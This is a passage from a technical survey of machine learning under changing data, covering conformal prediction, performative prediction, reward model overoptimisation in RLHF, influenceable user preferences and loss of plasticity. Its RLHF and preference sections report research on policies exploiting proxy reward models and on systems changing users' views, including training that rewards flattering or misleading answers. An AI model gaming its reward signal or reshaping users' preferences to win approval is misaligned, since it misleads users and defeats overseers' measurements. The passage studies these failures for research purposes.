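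Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge that their measure does not rank agents. Two agents in the same environment usually reach different situations, so one may have lower regret only because it met situations in which it had little to gain by changing. A developer choosing between two systems therefore needs another criterion. Bowling and Elelimy suggest that a partial ordering may be possible, and they recommend the measure mainly for judging whether an agent adapts effectively.

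### Prediction sets that respond to their own errors

The last proposal is about forecasts instead of actions. Conformal inference turns a program's single prediction into a set of plausible answers. If 90% of the program's errors on a separate batch of past cases were smaller than 5, the set consists of all values within 5 of the program's next prediction. It contains the correct answer about 90% of the time if the data are exchangeable (every ordering of them is equally likely), but drift violates this condition.

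Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, correct the sets as errors occur. Let m be the target miss rate, here 0.1, and m_t the miss rate that the method aims for at step t. After each prediction it makes the update

m_(t+1) = m_t + η × (m − err_t)

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With η = 0.005, a miss lowers m_t by 0.0045, which makes later sets wider, and a hit raises it by 0.0005, which makes them narrower. The two balance when there are nine hits for every miss.

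The guarantee holds for any sequence of data, including one that an adversary designed. If m_t falls below 0, the next set contains every possible answer and can't miss, so m_t rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so m_t falls. Because m_t can never go far outside the range from 0 to 1, hits and misses must balance in the long run. After T steps, the difference between the actual miss rate and the target is at most

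(max(m₁, 1 − m₁) + η) / (Tη)

Starting from m₁ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and 0.018 after 10,000. A larger step size gives a tighter bound but can make the sets useless. With η = 1, a miss lowers m_t from 0.3 to −0.6, and each hit adds only 0.1, so the next six sets contain every possible answer. The long-run miss rate would be close to 10%, but mainly because the method alternates between sets that contain every answer and sets that are too narrow.

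We can therefore infer little about any particular case from correct coverage over time. Suppose markets are in crisis on 10% of days. A forecaster whose prediction sets always contain the outcome on normal days and never during a crisis has exactly 90% coverage. Gibbs and Candès show that coverage is approximately right for most individual steps only under further conditions, including small shifts and a prediction method with a certain simple form.

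They tested the method on stock market volatility with η = 0.005 and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. For Fannie Mae, a mortgage company at the centre of the 2008 financial crisis, fixed conformal sets often missed during the crisis, while the adaptive sets kept coverage close to 90%. The paper's main comparison shows four of the 12 stocks tested, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method performed well on all 12. The method also requires each prediction to be checked against the outcome soon after it is made, which is easy for share prices but not for a ten-year medical prognosis.

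### What each proposal holds fixed

Every one of these proposals allows more kinds of change than the standard objectives, but each still takes something as given.

| Proposal | What can change | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DRO and robust MDPs | The distribution or the transitions, within limits | The ambiguity set |
| Infra-Bayesianism | Whatever a true hypothesis leaves open | The class of hypotheses and the reward function |
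| Hindsight rationality | The environment, almost without restriction | The set of deviations and the reward function |
| Adaptive conformal inference | The data, without restriction | The target miss rate and what counts as a miss |

Some of these assumptions can be relaxed by making a different one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Decision Dependent Ambiguity Sets* (2018) lets the set of distributions considered depend on the decision, which suits a bank whose interest rates affect how many borrowers default. The bank must then specify in advance which set goes with each interest rate. A designer could instead include every possible distribution, but the guarantee would then be no better than the worst single outcome.

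Regret also depends on the comparison class, which is the set of deviations the agent is judged against. If that class contains only "always go left" and "always go right", an agent can have no regret even when alternating between them would do better. A larger class makes the criterion more demanding, and the agent may need more experience to satisfy it.

The reward function is harder to leave unspecified. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) includes rewards in its uncertainty set, so a policy can be optimized for the worst case among several possible reward functions. Someone still has to choose those functions. If users come to want something that none of the functions describes, the policy can serve users badly even though its worst-case guarantee still holds.

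## Systems that change their own data

If a bank's model sets interest rates that push some borrowers into default, those defaults become part of the data the bank later uses to retrain the model. Because the model itself causes this shift in the data, the bank cannot wait for the shift to pass or estimate it from data that predate the model.

### Stable points and optimal points

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. They write D(θ) for the distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ, and judge the model by its performative risk:

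PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is an input paired with its outcome. In the ordinary risk, changing θ changes only the loss, but here it also changes the distribution. The theory still assumes that the same model produces the same distribution whenever someone deploys it.

An optimal point is a θ with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a θ that has the lowest loss on the data it produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An example in the paper shows that the two can differ.

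A feature X is either +1 or −1. The outcome is 1 with probability 1/2 + (μ + εθ)X and otherwise 0, and the model predicts a probability of 1/2 + θX. Here μ is the feature's own effect on the outcome and ε is the strength of the prediction's effect. Under squared loss, the best prediction is the true probability, so each retraining replaces θ with

θ_next = μ + εθ

Let μ = 0.1 and ε = 0.25. Starting from θ = 0, retraining gives 0.1, then 0.125, then 0.131, and settles at μ/(1 − ε) ≈ 0.133. The performative risk is the variance of the outcome plus the squared error in the predicted probability:

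PR(θ) = [1/4 − (μ + εθ)²] + [(μ + εθ) − θ]²

This is lowest at μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2.

| | Stable point | Optimal point |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.133 | 0.2 |
| Predicted probability when X = 1 | 63.3% | 70% |
| True probability when X = 1 | 63.3% | 65% |
| Loss from unpredictable outcomes | 0.2322 | 0.2275 |
| Loss from wrong probabilities | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Total loss | 0.2322 | 0.2300 |

The optimal model exaggerates by five percentage points. This adds 0.0025 to the loss, but the exaggeration also makes outcomes more predictable, which lowers the loss by 0.0047 and registers as accuracy under the objective. If the outcome is loan default, the bank has lowered its prediction loss by pushing the default rates of risky and safe borrowers further apart.

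### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if

ε < γ/β

In the general theorem, ε limits how far the distribution moves, in Wasserstein distance, per unit change in the parameters. γ (not the discount factor here) is the minimum curvature of the loss in the parameters. β limits how quickly the gradient of the loss changes with the parameters or the data. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

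For a forecast of a single number under squared loss, γ equals β, so the condition is ε < 1. Suppose the forecast starts 8 units from the stable point. If raising the forecast by 1 raises the outcome by 0.5, successive retrainings shrink the gap to 4, then 2, then 1. If the outcome rises by 1.2 instead, each retraining widens the gap by 20%.

Retraining can fail to settle if any one of the three conditions (limited sensitivity, enough curvature and a smooth loss) is missing. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) also states that the guarantee requires all three conditions. Large neural networks generally lack the required curvature, so the theorem does not cover them.

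Convergence does not ensure a low loss either. The distance between a stable and an optimal point is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how quickly the loss changes with the data, so the two are close if the model's influence on the data, ε, is weak. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable point can maximize performative risk, even when retraining converges to it.

The coin example can also show this if μ = 0, so that the feature is uninformative at first, and ε = 0.6. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so θ converges to 0, where the model leaves the coin fair and has a loss of 0.25, the highest for any θ. A model with θ = 0.5 would predict 100% when X = 1, raise the true probability to 80%, and have a loss of 0.20.

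Whether a developer should prefer the stable or the optimal point therefore depends on whether the system's influence on outcomes is desirable. For example, a good collision warning makes its own prediction false by prompting the driver to brake, and it is preferable to a more accurate system that lets the crash happen.

The training method also affects whether a learner approaches a stable point or an optimal one. According to *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), updates that treat the distribution as fixed lead to stable points, while updates that include the prediction's effect on the distribution lead to optimal points. A developer might therefore hope to prevent a system from exploiting its influence by using only the first kind of update.

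### What switches the incentive on

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. They built small environments to test how reliably a learner's incentives to change its own data stay hidden, and what makes the learner act on them.

In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting adds 0.5 to the current reward but subtracts 1 from the next one. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The researchers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent is supposed to consider only the current reward and defect. If it cooperates, it has learned to improve its own future situation. In another test, a program predicts two random numbers with a mean of zero, and predicting more than 0.5 for one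 of them removes the noise from the other at the next step.

Ordinary algorithms almost never exploited these effects. The incentive to exploit them appeared when the researchers added population-based training, even though the reward and loss functions had not changed. This method runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. A learner that cooperates tends to score well because it cooperated a step earlier, so selection spreads it through the population. Larger populations and more frequent selection made the failures more common.

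Cooperation also arose without outer selection. Q-learning with a discount factor of zero cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. An agent that usually repeats its last action mostly cooperates after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defects after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. It can therefore credit its current action with a benefit that came from the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topic it showed them, and used the service less if it showed them topics they disliked. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests and the mix of users faster. At any given accuracy above 60%, recommenders trained this way caused more change than the others. The researchers programmed the simulated users to respond this way, so the result is evidence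 about training methods and not about real audiences. Still, a company that runs several recommenders for months and keeps the one with the most clicks is selecting in a similar way, even if each recommender learns only from immediate clicks.

The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefits of one learner's actions go to another. This reduced the behaviour to nearly normal levels in the small tests, although with ten learners and selection at every step, the learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping did not work well in the recommender simulation.

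### How a policy leaves its reward model's data

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy changes its own data by design. The reward model learns from comparisons between answers that an early version of the policy wrote. Training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score answers unlike any it learned from. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons while the policy concentrates on the answers that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to favour apologies, and the policy apologised persistently until training collapsed.

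Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked its score from the gold model.

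They measured the policy's movement by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the initial policy, the average of log[π(y)/π_initial(y)] over the new policy's answers y. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score followed

best-of-n sampling: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. If a were 1 and b were 0.2 for best-of-n, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and return to its starting value at d = 5, even though the proxy score keeps rising.

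Random errors in the proxy would not produce this fall under standard assumptions. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of gold score on average, so the gold score still rises. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

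Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the scores were barely better than with none. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but did not exploit the proxy more.

Later work found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies language models that act as judges. When the judge reasoned in writing before scoring, its rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between training steps 320 and 460, while the gold model's rating fell from 803 to 502. The ratings are on different scales, so only their directions can be compared. *Reward Hacking in the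 Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that judges of this kind do better than simpler ones on validation tests but often do worse during policy training.

The gold score doesn't have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. Its scores are all wrong but rank the answers correctly, so using them to choose the best of n does no harm. All these measurements use a model as the standard, so a fall in the gold score doesn't prove that people would like the answers less.

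### Limiting how far the policy moves

The usual safeguard subtracts a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL divergence between the current policy and the initial one. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty acted like stopping training early. At any given KL divergence, the gold score was about the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

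Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons M behind its reward model. In their simplified model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The gain over the initial policy is then at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

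where K is the limit on the KL divergence and p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

Comparisons therefore have steeply diminishing returns. With p = 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to a million raises the bound by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues tested this pattern with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. Their formula explained 97–99% of the variation in performance.

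A limit on KL divergence restricts how far a model moves from its starting point on average, which makes it a poor defence against rare disasters. As Gao and colleagues note, a well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small. Raising the probability of a disastrous answer from one in a million to 1% requires a divergence of only about 0.08 nats, compared with 5.9 nats for choosing the best of 1,000 answers.

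Limiting each update separately gives a weaker guarantee still. Margapuri and Teber (2026), in *PRAXIS*, prove a per-update bound for a system that chooses its own training data. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the rest of the objective stays fixed, a limit of 0.0001 nats per update keeps the change in the objective below about 0.014 per step. After 100 steps, however, these changes could add up to the largest change possible.

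### Collecting fresh labels

Developers can instead collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that if their constants stay the same from round to round, splitting the same total movement into k rounds adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Going from two rounds to four would therefore add only as much as going from one to two.

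Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but a little remained after the fourth with every design, and most methods gained less after the third. Training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds worked best, but it takes more computation each round. Restarting the policy from its original version each round was reliable but discarded earlier progress. Policies continued from earlier rounds often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

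The form of the labels matters too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), updating a reward model that predicted only a numerical score corrected it each time, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 steps. A reward model that also learned from an expert model's written feedback was more robust.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids collecting new labels by applying importance weighting to the old comparisons, so that they better represent the current policy's answers. This led to a higher final reward than standard training. Importance weighting can't supply information about answers that the early policy never gave.

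Fresh labels can correct a reward model that is out of date because its policy has changed, but they cannot correct for the policy's effect on the people who provide the labels. Retraining on those people's judgements is repeated retraining on performative data, meaning data that the deployed system has influenced. This process may settle at a point where users approve of the system because it has shaped what they approve of.

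### Whose preferences count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) extend the Markov decision process (MDP) to cover this case. They add a cognitive state, which includes a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, and each cognitive state has its own reward function. Treating the cognitive state as part of the ordinary state would make the environment stationary, as with the hidden grid worlds, but the designer would still have to decide which reward function should score each action.

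In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob initially values seeing them at −100, but they turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values seeing them at +100. At each of three steps, he reports a reward based on his current values, giving −100, +100 and +100. A system that maximises the sum of these rewards will therefore convert him, even though he would have objected at the start.

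They compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Objective | Who judges each action | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
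| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their preferences |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that moment, but the system must not alter how preferences develop | May permit little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring all later steps | Allows quick influence and limits what the system can do |
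| Privileged reward | One reward function that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person might come to have | May permit nothing except inaction |

Several of these resemble current practice. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to real-time reward. RLHF for language models resembles final reward because people judge an answer after reading it, so training can reward answers that flatter or mislead them.

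A system that optimizes a person's initial reward function can still have a reason to change that person. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. A system that follows his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would then rate each step at −10.

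Shortening the system's planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and makes slow investments in changing people less worthwhile, but it also makes the system ignore delayed costs. Clickbait earns more clicks today but loses the user's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has a reason to avoid it. However, in a simple class of cases with two reward functions and an irreversible change, real-time reward with a long enough horizon favours influence whenever the changed person gives higher rewards on average.

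The paper's own proposal, ParetoUD, accepts a policy only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could come to have. It then excludes any policy that another acceptable one improves on. For Bob, the only acceptable policy is to do nothing, which protects him. But a tutor or a therapy chatbot is useful largely because it changes people, and those changes may score worse than doing nothing under some of the reward functions they could come to have. Applying this rule, or any of the others that refer to life without the system, also requires defining "doing nothing", which is hard for a service that people already use every day.

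The mathematics alone can't determine which influence is legitimate. Suppose Bob's system instead encourages exercise, which he hates at first and later values. The rewards are still −100 and +100. Many people would now favour the influence, but any objective that depends only on the numbers must treat the two cases alike. The examples from Carroll and colleagues are deliberately simple, and they show that each objective can fail but not how often. The researchers remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

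Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose that a system's target should be how people's preferences develop. They review evidence that people form preferences partly when asked about them. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when a description gives its survival rate than when it gives the equivalent death rate, so there may be no settled preference for even a careful survey to measure. On their view, a system should keep changes in people's values coherent, free of manipulation and acceptable to those people on reflection. This would permit good tutoring, which a ban on influence might not. But a system can also influence people's reflection, so a developer would need a standard for sound reflection that doesn't depend on the user's approval alone.

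## Experiments on systems that keep adapting

Windows, restarts and change detectors determine which data a learner uses. Their guarantees assume that the learner can use new data as effectively after the thousandth change as after the first, but neural networks often can't. The ability to keep learning after long training is called plasticity, and researchers test it by changing the data at chosen points during training.

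### Two thousand small tasks

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) built a long sequence of tasks from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. In each task, a network learns to distinguish two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, using 600 images of each. It is then tested on 200 new images before the next task begins with another pair. The 1,000 kinds of object allow about half a million pairs, and later tasks are no harder than earlier ones. The network keeps its weights from task to task, except those leading into its two output units.

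On early tasks, the networks classified up to 88% of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy had fallen close to or below that of a linear network at every step size shown. A linear network only adds up weighted pixel values, so a deep network that does no better has lost the benefit of its extra layers. Well-tuned networks improved over the first tasks before they declined, so a short experiment would have made long training look helpful.

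The researchers found the same rise and fall with images of handwritten digits when they scrambled the pixels in a new way for each of 800 tasks. Smaller networks lost more plasticity, but networks with 10,000 units per layer also lost some. Performance fell across tasks even when the scrambling changed only once every million images.

### What changes inside the network

The learning algorithm is the same in every task, so the cause must lie in the weights. A network starts its first task with small random weights, but it starts its thousandth with the weights it learned on the 999th. Dohare and colleagues measured three changes that accompany the decline.

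A typical unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise. If the sum is negative for every example, small changes to the unit's incoming weights don't affect the loss, so training stops adjusting them, and the unit is called dead. In one test on scrambled digits, up to 25% of the units were dead after 800 tasks.

The weights also grow. Many modern networks rescale a layer's output to a standard size, so doubling the layer's weights leaves the output the same but halves the gradient. The gradient sets the size of each training step, so each step is half as long and changes the weights by a quarter as much relative to their size. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) reports that keeping this relative change, the effective learning rate, from falling too far reduces the loss of plasticity, and that raising it again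 can restore many of the conditions of early training.

Finally, the units become redundant. The researchers measured this by a layer's effective rank, which is roughly the number of units needed to reproduce its output. The effective rank is 4 if four independent patterns contribute equally to the output, but about 1.2 if one contributes 97% and the others 1% each. A layer with a low effective rank provides few distinct features for learning the next task.

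These three measures don't fully explain the decline. Dropout, which randomly switches units off during training, made the loss of plasticity worse but left all three about the same.

### Continual backpropagation

The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one operation to ordinary training: it regularly replaces the least useful units with new ones. It tracks each unit's usefulness with a running average:

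utility ← 0.99 × utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the sizes of the outgoing weights)

A unit has low utility if it is seldom active or if its outgoing weights are small. Its replacement gets random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, so it doesn't change the network's outputs at first. The new unit's utility also starts at zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement for a set number of updates. In one experiment, the algorithm replaced only about one unit every 200 updates in a layer of 512.

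Continual backpropagation performed best on the ImageNet tasks. Dohare and colleagues conclude that only algorithms that keep adding random variation maintain plasticity indefinitely, but their results are less clear-cut. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights and adds no randomness, kept improving the network's performance over at least 5,000 ImageNet tasks. On scrambled digits, it slowed the decline but did not stop it. Adam, one of the most widely used training algorithms, made the decline much worse.

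### Forgetting is a different problem

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge when a network trains on something new. For example, a network that learns to recognise cats and then trains only on houses may stop recognising cats. This differs from loss of plasticity, which is a decline in the ability to learn new things, and a network can have either problem without the other.

An experiment with CIFAR-100, a collection of small images of 100 kinds of object, separates the two. Dohare and colleagues trained a network on five kinds, then added five more at a time while continuing to train on the old ones. Since the task gets harder as kinds are added, they compared the network at each stage with a new one trained from scratch on the same images. The original network did better at first, but it began to fall behind after 40 kinds, and with all 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

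Forgetting can't explain this gap, because the old images stayed in the training data. The network's accuracy on a kind of object was also unrelated to when that kind was introduced. Continual backpropagation eliminated the gap.

Forgetting and loss of plasticity need different remedies. *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* (Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort, 2022) describes replay, or training again on stored examples, as an effective way to prevent forgetting. But the CIFAR-100 network still lost plasticity, even though it was retrained on all the examples it had seen.

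### Abrupt and gradual change

Most of these tests switch tasks in a single step. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, examined whether the abruptness matters. In one test, a network has to memorise random labels for images of digits, and each new task assigns new labels. With abrupt switches, an ordinary network's accuracy on its own training images fell from 100% to chance within about 50 tasks.

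They then spread each switch over many small steps. The target for each image moved from the old label to equal probabilities for all labels, then to the new label. With 50 steps per switch, accuracy stayed close to 100%. With two steps it fell, but less than with one. A small language model learning a series of ciphers showed the same pattern when a growing share of its examples came from the new cipher. Their mathematical explanation is that a small change moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them. The proof assumes that each change stretches or rotates the loss landscape only slightly.

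Liu and Mou conclude that standard benchmarks may exaggerate the problem, since much real change is gradual. The cipher test supports this better than the test with random labels, in which the network has to return to equal probabilities halfway through every switch. This unlearning might help regardless of the speed of change.

Gradual change isn't always enough, however. Dohare and colleagues had already tested a slowly changing problem in which one bit of the input flips at regular intervals. The error fell and then rose with all six types of unit they tried. Their network had five hidden units to approximate a function built from 100, so it had to keep adapting, as the big world hypothesis predicts for small agents. Gradual change may give less protection to networks that can't fit each task fully.

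### Continual training of language models

The networks in these tests are tiny by the standards of modern AI. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They trained each model on 5 billion tokens of English, then the same amount of Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian, and then started again with new text.

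After each cycle, the researchers copied the model, trained the copy on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was new to the model each time. This measures the model's ability to learn without also testing its memory of the other eight languages.

Every model eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest deteriorated from the first cycle onwards, while the model with 83 million parameters improved until the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% before its decline began. For a model with P parameters, the decline began after about

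1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. A model ten times as large therefore lasts only about 6.7 times as long. For a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and for seven billion, after about 9 trillion. The researchers point out that this fits earlier work by Springer and colleagues, who found that billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens, but saw no consistent effect in seven-billion-parameter models at that point.

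These predictions come from extending a line well beyond the eight small models it was fitted to, two of which fit it poorly. The effects are also small, and differences between languages often hid them, because a model that had just been trained on English learned Vietnamese faster than one that had just been trained on Japanese.

The researchers also trained three of the smaller models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and these too became slower at learning Vietnamese. The 27-million-parameter model fell below its starting level after 475 billion tokens, compared with 320 billion when the languages alternated. Change may therefore speed up the loss of plasticity, but models can lose plasticity without it. A system trained in a stationary environment can become worse at adapting to the first change in that environment, and its loss on the training distribution may not show this.

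The experiment also weakens the earlier explanations. In the 53-million-parameter model, more than 95% of the units in one layer became nearly inactive. But in the 12-million-parameter model, the share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while learning kept getting worse. In the 106-million-parameter model, the average weight shrank for 12 cycles while learning declined. All the models used weight decay, a close relative of L2 regularisation, at a strength common for language models. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite work in which stronger weight decay preserved more plasticity but led to a higher loss in initial training.

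### An ant on changing ground

In reinforcement learning, the data change even if the environment doesn't, because the agent visits different states as its policy improves. Dohare and colleagues trained PPO to make a simulated ant-like robot walk, and changed the friction between its feet and the floor every 2 million steps. PPO learned well until the first change, then did worse after each change. Tuning its optimiser helped but didn't prevent a decline. Agents that also used L2 regularisation, with or without continual backpropagation, got worse at each change but then largely recovered.

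When the researchers kept friction constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode, and most of the network's units had become dormant. With continual backpropagation and a small amount of L2 regularisation, performance kept rising for all 50 million steps. L2 regularisation alone stopped the weights from growing, but made them so small that the agent couldn't commit to good behaviour.

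### Forgetting on purpose

Even an agent that can still learn may act on old information. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent in a single environment that may change at any step without warning. The agent keeps its old value estimates for states it no longer visits, however much the environment has changed.

Their method makes these estimates fade. At each step it picks states at random, whether or not the agent has been there, and moves their values towards a baseline b:

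Q(s, a) ← (1 − η) × Q(s, a) + η × b

Here η is the forgetting rate. New experience keeps correcting the values of states the agent visits often, while the values of other states drift towards b. The idea comes from models of how rodents choose when rewards change. A neural network has no table of values to edit, so the method adds a term to the training loss that pulls the network's predictions towards the faded values.

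Fading also makes the agent explore if the baseline is high enough. Suppose the slot-machine learner has moved to the arm that pays 0.5, and its estimate for the abandoned arm is 0. The estimate fades toward a baseline of 0.6, closing 1% of the remaining gap at each step. After about 180 steps it passes 0.5, and the learner tries the abandoned arm again.

Störck and colleagues added value decay to DQN on four tasks and to SAC, a similar method for continuous actions, on two. They compared value decay with the unmodified algorithms, periodic network resets, a penalty for moving away from the initial weights, and PPO. The table gives the average return over all of training, where higher is better. Returns are comparable only within a row.

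| Task and change | DQN or SAC | With value decay | With resets | With weight penalty | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart; the pushing force weakens | 98.9 | 394.3 | 213.8 | 108.3 | 475.5 |
| Drive a car up a hill; the engine weakens | −187.3 | −177.3 | −187.3 | −171.9 | −147.8 |
| Balance a pendulum; the cart's mass falls | 945.0 | 984.1 | 911.0 | 901.1 | 860.1 |
| Land a spacecraft (continuous controls); the target pad switches | −25.7 | −0.3 | −4.1 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
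| Land a spacecraft (discrete controls); the target pad switches | −280.6 | 14.3 | 1.8 | 6.2 | 24.1 |
| Pick one of two boxes; the correct box switches | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Value decay improved on the unmodified algorithm in all six tasks and had the best average rank, but its lead over PPO was not statistically significant. PPO came first in three tasks and value decay in two. PPO has an advantage under change because, unlike DQN and SAC, it learns only from recent experience. In the spacecraft task with discrete controls, a version of DQN that the researchers froze after 200,000 steps averaged −110.9, which was better than the version that kept learning.

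PPO's strong results seem to conflict with its collapse in the ant experiment, possibly because these runs lasted only 1 or 2 million steps, while the ant's performance kept rising for about 3 million. PPO's return on the pendulum did drop sharply late in training.

Value decay helps partly by preventing runaway value estimates, which can arise even in a fixed environment. In the hill task, each step loses 1 point, so no state is worth more than −1, but DQN came to assign large positive values to states near the goal. Even Double DQN, a variant designed to limit such errors, reached about 6,000, while value decay kept the estimates within a few tens. When the researchers removed the changes, value decay still improved learning in every task except the one with the boxes.

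The method also has to generate plausible states at random. This is easy for a pole on a cart, but hard for an agent that sees through a camera.

### Adapting without changing the weights

A model whose weights stay fixed can't lose plasticity while in use. Such a model can still adapt through in-context reinforcement learning, where it chooses actions based on a record of its recent actions and rewards, known as its context. Researchers can train it on the histories of another learning algorithm, so that it learns to continue the improvement in the record.

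Run and Ding point out that more context usually provides more evidence if the task stays the same, but may be harmful if the task changes. Suppose a delivery agent's context contains 80 successful trips through a north gate, which then closes for good. After ten failures, the record still shows 80 successes in 90 attempts. Whether the agent tries another gate depends on how it learned to interpret such records. If the rules never changed within a training task, the order of the trials was uninformative and the agent could do well by counting successes, so the assumption of a stationary environment is built into its fixed weights.

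Deleting old records doesn't always work, because the gate may reopen. Different changes also invalidate different parts of a record. If the customer wants a different parcel, the record of where each gate leads is still correct. If the robot's controls are rewired, the map is still correct, but the record of which command turns left is wrong.

Even a valid record may replace only part of the learning, as it did for the mushroom-collecting agents whose weights Tang and colleagues froze.

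Run and Ding argue that average return is not enough to show that an agent adapts. Suppose the environment changes once, halfway through 1,000 steps. Agent A earns 1 per step except in the 100 steps right after the change, when it earns nothing. Agent B earns 0.9 at every step, so both average 0.9. If the environment instead changed every 100 steps, A would earn nothing after the first change and average 0.1, while B would still average 0.9.

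They therefore recommend reporting several other measures. One is recovery time after a change, which is 100 steps for A. Another is dynamic regret. If the best possible reward is always 1, dynamic regret is 100 for both agents in the first case, but 900 for A and 100 for B in the second. A third is sensitivity to stale context, which a researcher could test by comparing the same agent's rewards with and without the records from before the change. They also want tests to vary how often the environment changes and how easily the agent can observe it.

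### What the experimenter decides

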